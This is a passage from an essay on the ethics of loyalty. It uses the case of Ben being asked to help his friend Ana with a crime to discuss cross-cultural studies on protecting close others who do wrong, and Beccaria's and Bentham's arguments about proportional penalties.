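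Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (2024), show how many responses people consider. In one study, 167 Americans and 171 Japanese people imagined seeing someone close to them commit a crime while a police officer stood nearby and failed to notice. They then wrote down what they would do. The researchers sorted the answers into seven kinds:

- telling the offender that the act was wrong
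- asking why they did it
- persuading them to put it right
- reporting them
- avoiding them in future
- supporting them, for example by helping them escape
- doing nothing

The severity of a crime affected what people said they would do, but differently in the two countries. Americans were more likely to say they would do nothing when the crime was minor, and more likely to say they would tell the offender the act was wrong when it was serious. Japanese participants were more likely to say they would tell the offender this when the crime was minor. They were also much more likely than Americans to say they would try to persuade the offender to put things right, for instance by going to the police.

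The one-way constraint also applies to these responses. If Ben would report Ana for a theft, he should also report her for a killing, other things being equal. But he may report only the killing and still refuse to help with either crime.

### Hanged for a lamb

Treating unequal wrongs equally can be dangerous. Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same penalty, nothing deters people from the worse one when it offers a greater advantage. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned this into the rule that legislators should make the penalty for the greater of two offences heavy enough that someone choosing between them prefers the lesser. The same reasoning is behind the English proverb that one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. If robbery and murder both carry the death penalty, a robber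 has a reason to kill the only witness, because doing so may help him escape and won't increase his punishment if he is caught.

This partly applies to Ben. If he would keep his keys from a thief and a killer alike, his refusal gives Ana no reason to prefer stealing to killing. But the robber is dangerous because he already faces the worst penalty, whereas Ana has lost nothing when Ben turns her down. She can still go home, and she would risk losing her freedom and Ben's friendship if she did something worse.

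Beccaria's argument has more force against what Ben might do after refusing. If he cut Ana off for good because she had asked for help with a theft, he couldn't respond by ending the friendship if she later talked about killing someone. So he has a practical reason to respond mildly to the smaller wrong, besides the fact that it is smaller.

Ana might suggest that Ben follow Bentham's rule by lending his van to thieves but not to killers. That would give people a reason to steal rather than kill, but also a reason to steal rather than commit no crime. Very few people who want a neighbour's tools are choosing between theft and murder, so Ben would make many thefts easier in order to prevent hardly any killings. A court can punish theft more lightly than murder without encouraging theft, because the lighter punishment can still deter it.

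### Protecting a friend who has done something worse

Because Ana is his friend, Ben may find it harder to apply his ranking to her than to a stranger. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies, with 2,847 participants, on how people expect to respond when someone they know does wrong. Warren (2019) describes the first study in *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect them*. Participants named nine people, from distant acquaintances such as a postal worker to close ones such as a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each person commit a crime, which ranged from illegally downloading a file to burglary. They then imagined a police officer asking them about it, and said whether they would tell the truth or claim to know nothing.

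Participants were more likely to say they would lie for people close to them, and the effect was strongest for serious crimes. A similar pattern appeared for sexual harassment, from whistling to groping, regardless of the participants' gender or politics.

Walter Sowden, one of the researchers, explains in *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice* that the difference between friends and strangers grew with the severity of the crime. This doesn't have to mean that people protect their friends more as crimes get worse. Suppose people rate their willingness to lie about a download at 5 out of 6 for a friend and 4.5 for a stranger, and about a burglary at 4 for a friend and 2 for a stranger. The difference grows from 0.5 to 2, but people are less willing to lie about the burglary for friends and strangers alike.

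Baldwin and colleagues give averages from a similar experiment with 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people. Each participant imagined one person committing one crime and rated how likely they were to report it. The researchers reversed the answers, so 6 meant the participant was most likely to protect the offender.

| Participants | Someone close | Someone distant |
|---|---|---|
| American | 4.51 | 3.45 |
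| Japanese | 3.56 | 3.15 |

American and Japanese participants both protected people close to them more, but the difference was 1.06 points for Americans and only 0.41 for Japanese participants. Baldwin and colleagues report that in earlier American research the effect was largest for severe wrongs, at about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large.

Suppose someone would report a friend for a minor crime but lie to protect the same friend after a serious one. This need not breach the constraint, because the reason to help may be stronger after the serious crime, when the friend might face years in prison rather than a fine. If severity rises from 10 to 100 and closeness stays at 0.4, the reason not to lie rises from 4 to 40. If the reason to protect the friend rises from 2 to 50, the formula permits lying only about the serious crime. The example doesn't settle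 whether anyone should give that much weight to sparing a friend a deserved punishment, especially since the victim of a serious crime also has more at stake.

People seem to protect their friends even when they think the crimes are just as bad. In three of Weidman's studies, participants generally judged a crime just as immoral when someone close to them had committed it. The Psychonomic Society's *Am I My Brother's Keeper* describes related experiments in which, when it was clear what had happened, participants called the act unethical as often for a family member as for a stranger, but were less willing to report the family member to the police.

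Many people plan to deal with the offender themselves, which is how Weidman's participants justified protecting people close to them. Across five experiments with 2,170 people, *The Relational Nature of Punishment* likewise found that participants wanted less official punishment for someone close but were more likely to confront and punish that person themselves. Ben could do something similar by refusing Ana the van and having an angry conversation with her instead of calling the police.

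These findings can't show that it is right to protect a friend. The participants were predicting what they would do about imagined crimes, and Weidman and colleagues suspect that people may underestimate how willing they would be to lie. Even an accurate prediction shows only what someone would do. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) therefore separately examines whether people think it is morally right to treat those close to them differently. Even if they do, Ben would still have to ask whether they have good reasons.

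The research can still help people notice what influences them. Baldwin and colleagues asked 941 Americans to imagine visiting a human colony on a planet called Zorp. Some learned that the colonists made decisions in their own and their friends' interests, and others that the colonists considered the whole colony. The second group was less likely to protect an offender, whether close or distant. Weidman and colleagues found that people who thought about the dilemma in the third person, using their own names, were also less inclined to protect someone close who had committed a severe wrong, but this made no such difference for mild wrongs.

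Ben could try asking "Should Ben lend Ana the van?" instead of "Should I?" If he would say no to the first and yes to the second, he should check whether he has found a good reason to help Ana or just wants to avoid a quarrel. Thinking from a distance isn't always wiser, because it may lead people to overlook what they owe their friends.
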